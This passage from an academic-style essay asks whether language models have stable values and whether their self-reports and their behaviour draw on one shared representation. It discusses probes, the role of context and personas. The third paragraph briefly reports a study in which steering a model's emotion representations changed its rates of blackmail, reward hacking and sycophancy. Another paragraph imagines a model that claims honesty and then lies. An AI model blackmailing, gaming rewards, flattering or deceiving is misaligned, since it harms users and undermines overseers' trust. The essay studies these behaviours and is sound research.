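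Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement, which concerns whether it is useful for us to treat something as a single representation. This anticipates the objection that what a model represents can't depend on how good our tools are. They accept that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense. If so, low uniformity is a good reason not to trust one probe everywhere, but a much weaker reason to deny that self-report and behaviour depend on the same variable.

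A system can also use the same representation to produce opposite behaviours. Yetman imagines someone who reliably gets lost because they always hold the map of Toronto the wrong way round, but who is still using the map. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly argue that true beliefs are as useful to a model for deceiving as for telling the truth. A model that describes itself as honest and then lies might therefore use one representation of honesty for both. But a shared representation doesn't explain the selective steering of risk-taking, because changing it should still affect both self-report and action.

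Values raise a difficulty that beliefs don't, since a value isn't true or false. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, has the same problem applying the four criteria to emotions. Accuracy has no direct equivalent for emotions, and the closest is whether the state is appropriate to the situation, which is a normative question. Zare's main case is a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which changing the model's emotion representations altered its rates of blackmail, reward hacking and sycophancy. Zare regards this as strong evidence of a causal effect, but only weak evidence that the representations play the full role of emotions, which would include guiding attention, memory and readiness to act.

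A model's statement about its values, such as "I would never mislead a user", is true or false, and researchers can check it against the model's conduct. The priority that the model gives to honesty in a decision can be appropriate or inappropriate, but there is no set of correct answers to check it against. Researchers can therefore validate a truth direction on settled facts, but they need behavioural evidence from the start to validate a direction for valuing honesty.

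### Whether a value has to stay the same across contexts

A person who values honesty may tell a friend about a mistake and refuse to tell a violent pursuer where the friend is. We wouldn't say that the value has changed. Suppose that a model scores telling the truth as

2 × (usefulness of the information) − 3 × (harm from revealing it)

and tells the truth if the result is positive. With a usefulness of 3 and a harm of 1, the score is 3. With a usefulness of 1 and a harm of 3, it is −7. The verdict reverses although the weights, which represent the model's values, are the same. Different verdicts are therefore no evidence against a stable value. But they don't explain why a direction would change either, because a fixed direction can give a high score in one situation and a low score in another.

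When a model's verdict changes for reasons that shouldn't matter to a value, that is evidence against the model holding that value. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that deployment context changes a model's preferences far more than small changes in wording or random variation do. In 37% of pairs of contexts, the model's choices between countries differed significantly, and 60.8% of outcomes changed rank in at least one pair. The effects were largest where the choices had the least objective basis. These shifts might reflect a lack of stable values, but a model with one stable aim, such as meeting the user's expectations, could produce the same pattern. The paper doesn't separate changes in what the model prefers from changes in what it thinks the user expects.

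Researchers also may not know whose value they are measuring. If a model is playing a role, as Lampinen and colleagues suggest for their reversed conversations, its activations may reflect what the character values. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether a belief belongs to the model in general, to one running conversation or to a persona. They had models reason about a case, then generated several separate answers from the same reasoning. The models' beliefs changed meaningfully as they reasoned, so a model's beliefs at the start of a conversation may differ from its beliefs when it acts.

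Some change over a conversation is also reasonable. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a model should update its beliefs when it learns something new, and leave open how stable those beliefs need to be. A value might likewise change for good reasons after an argument. A change that reverses each time the model switches sides in a scripted debate is much harder to justify.

The shared-representation claim requires self-report and behaviour to change together when a value changes, but it allows the value to vary between contexts. If a role makes a model more willing to take risks, the model should also describe itself differently in that role. A fair test compares a self-report and a decision that follow the same conversation, even if both differ from what the model would say and do elsewhere. Comparing a questionnaire in an empty conversation with a task in the middle of a role-play can't test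 the claim, because any mismatch might come from the change of context.
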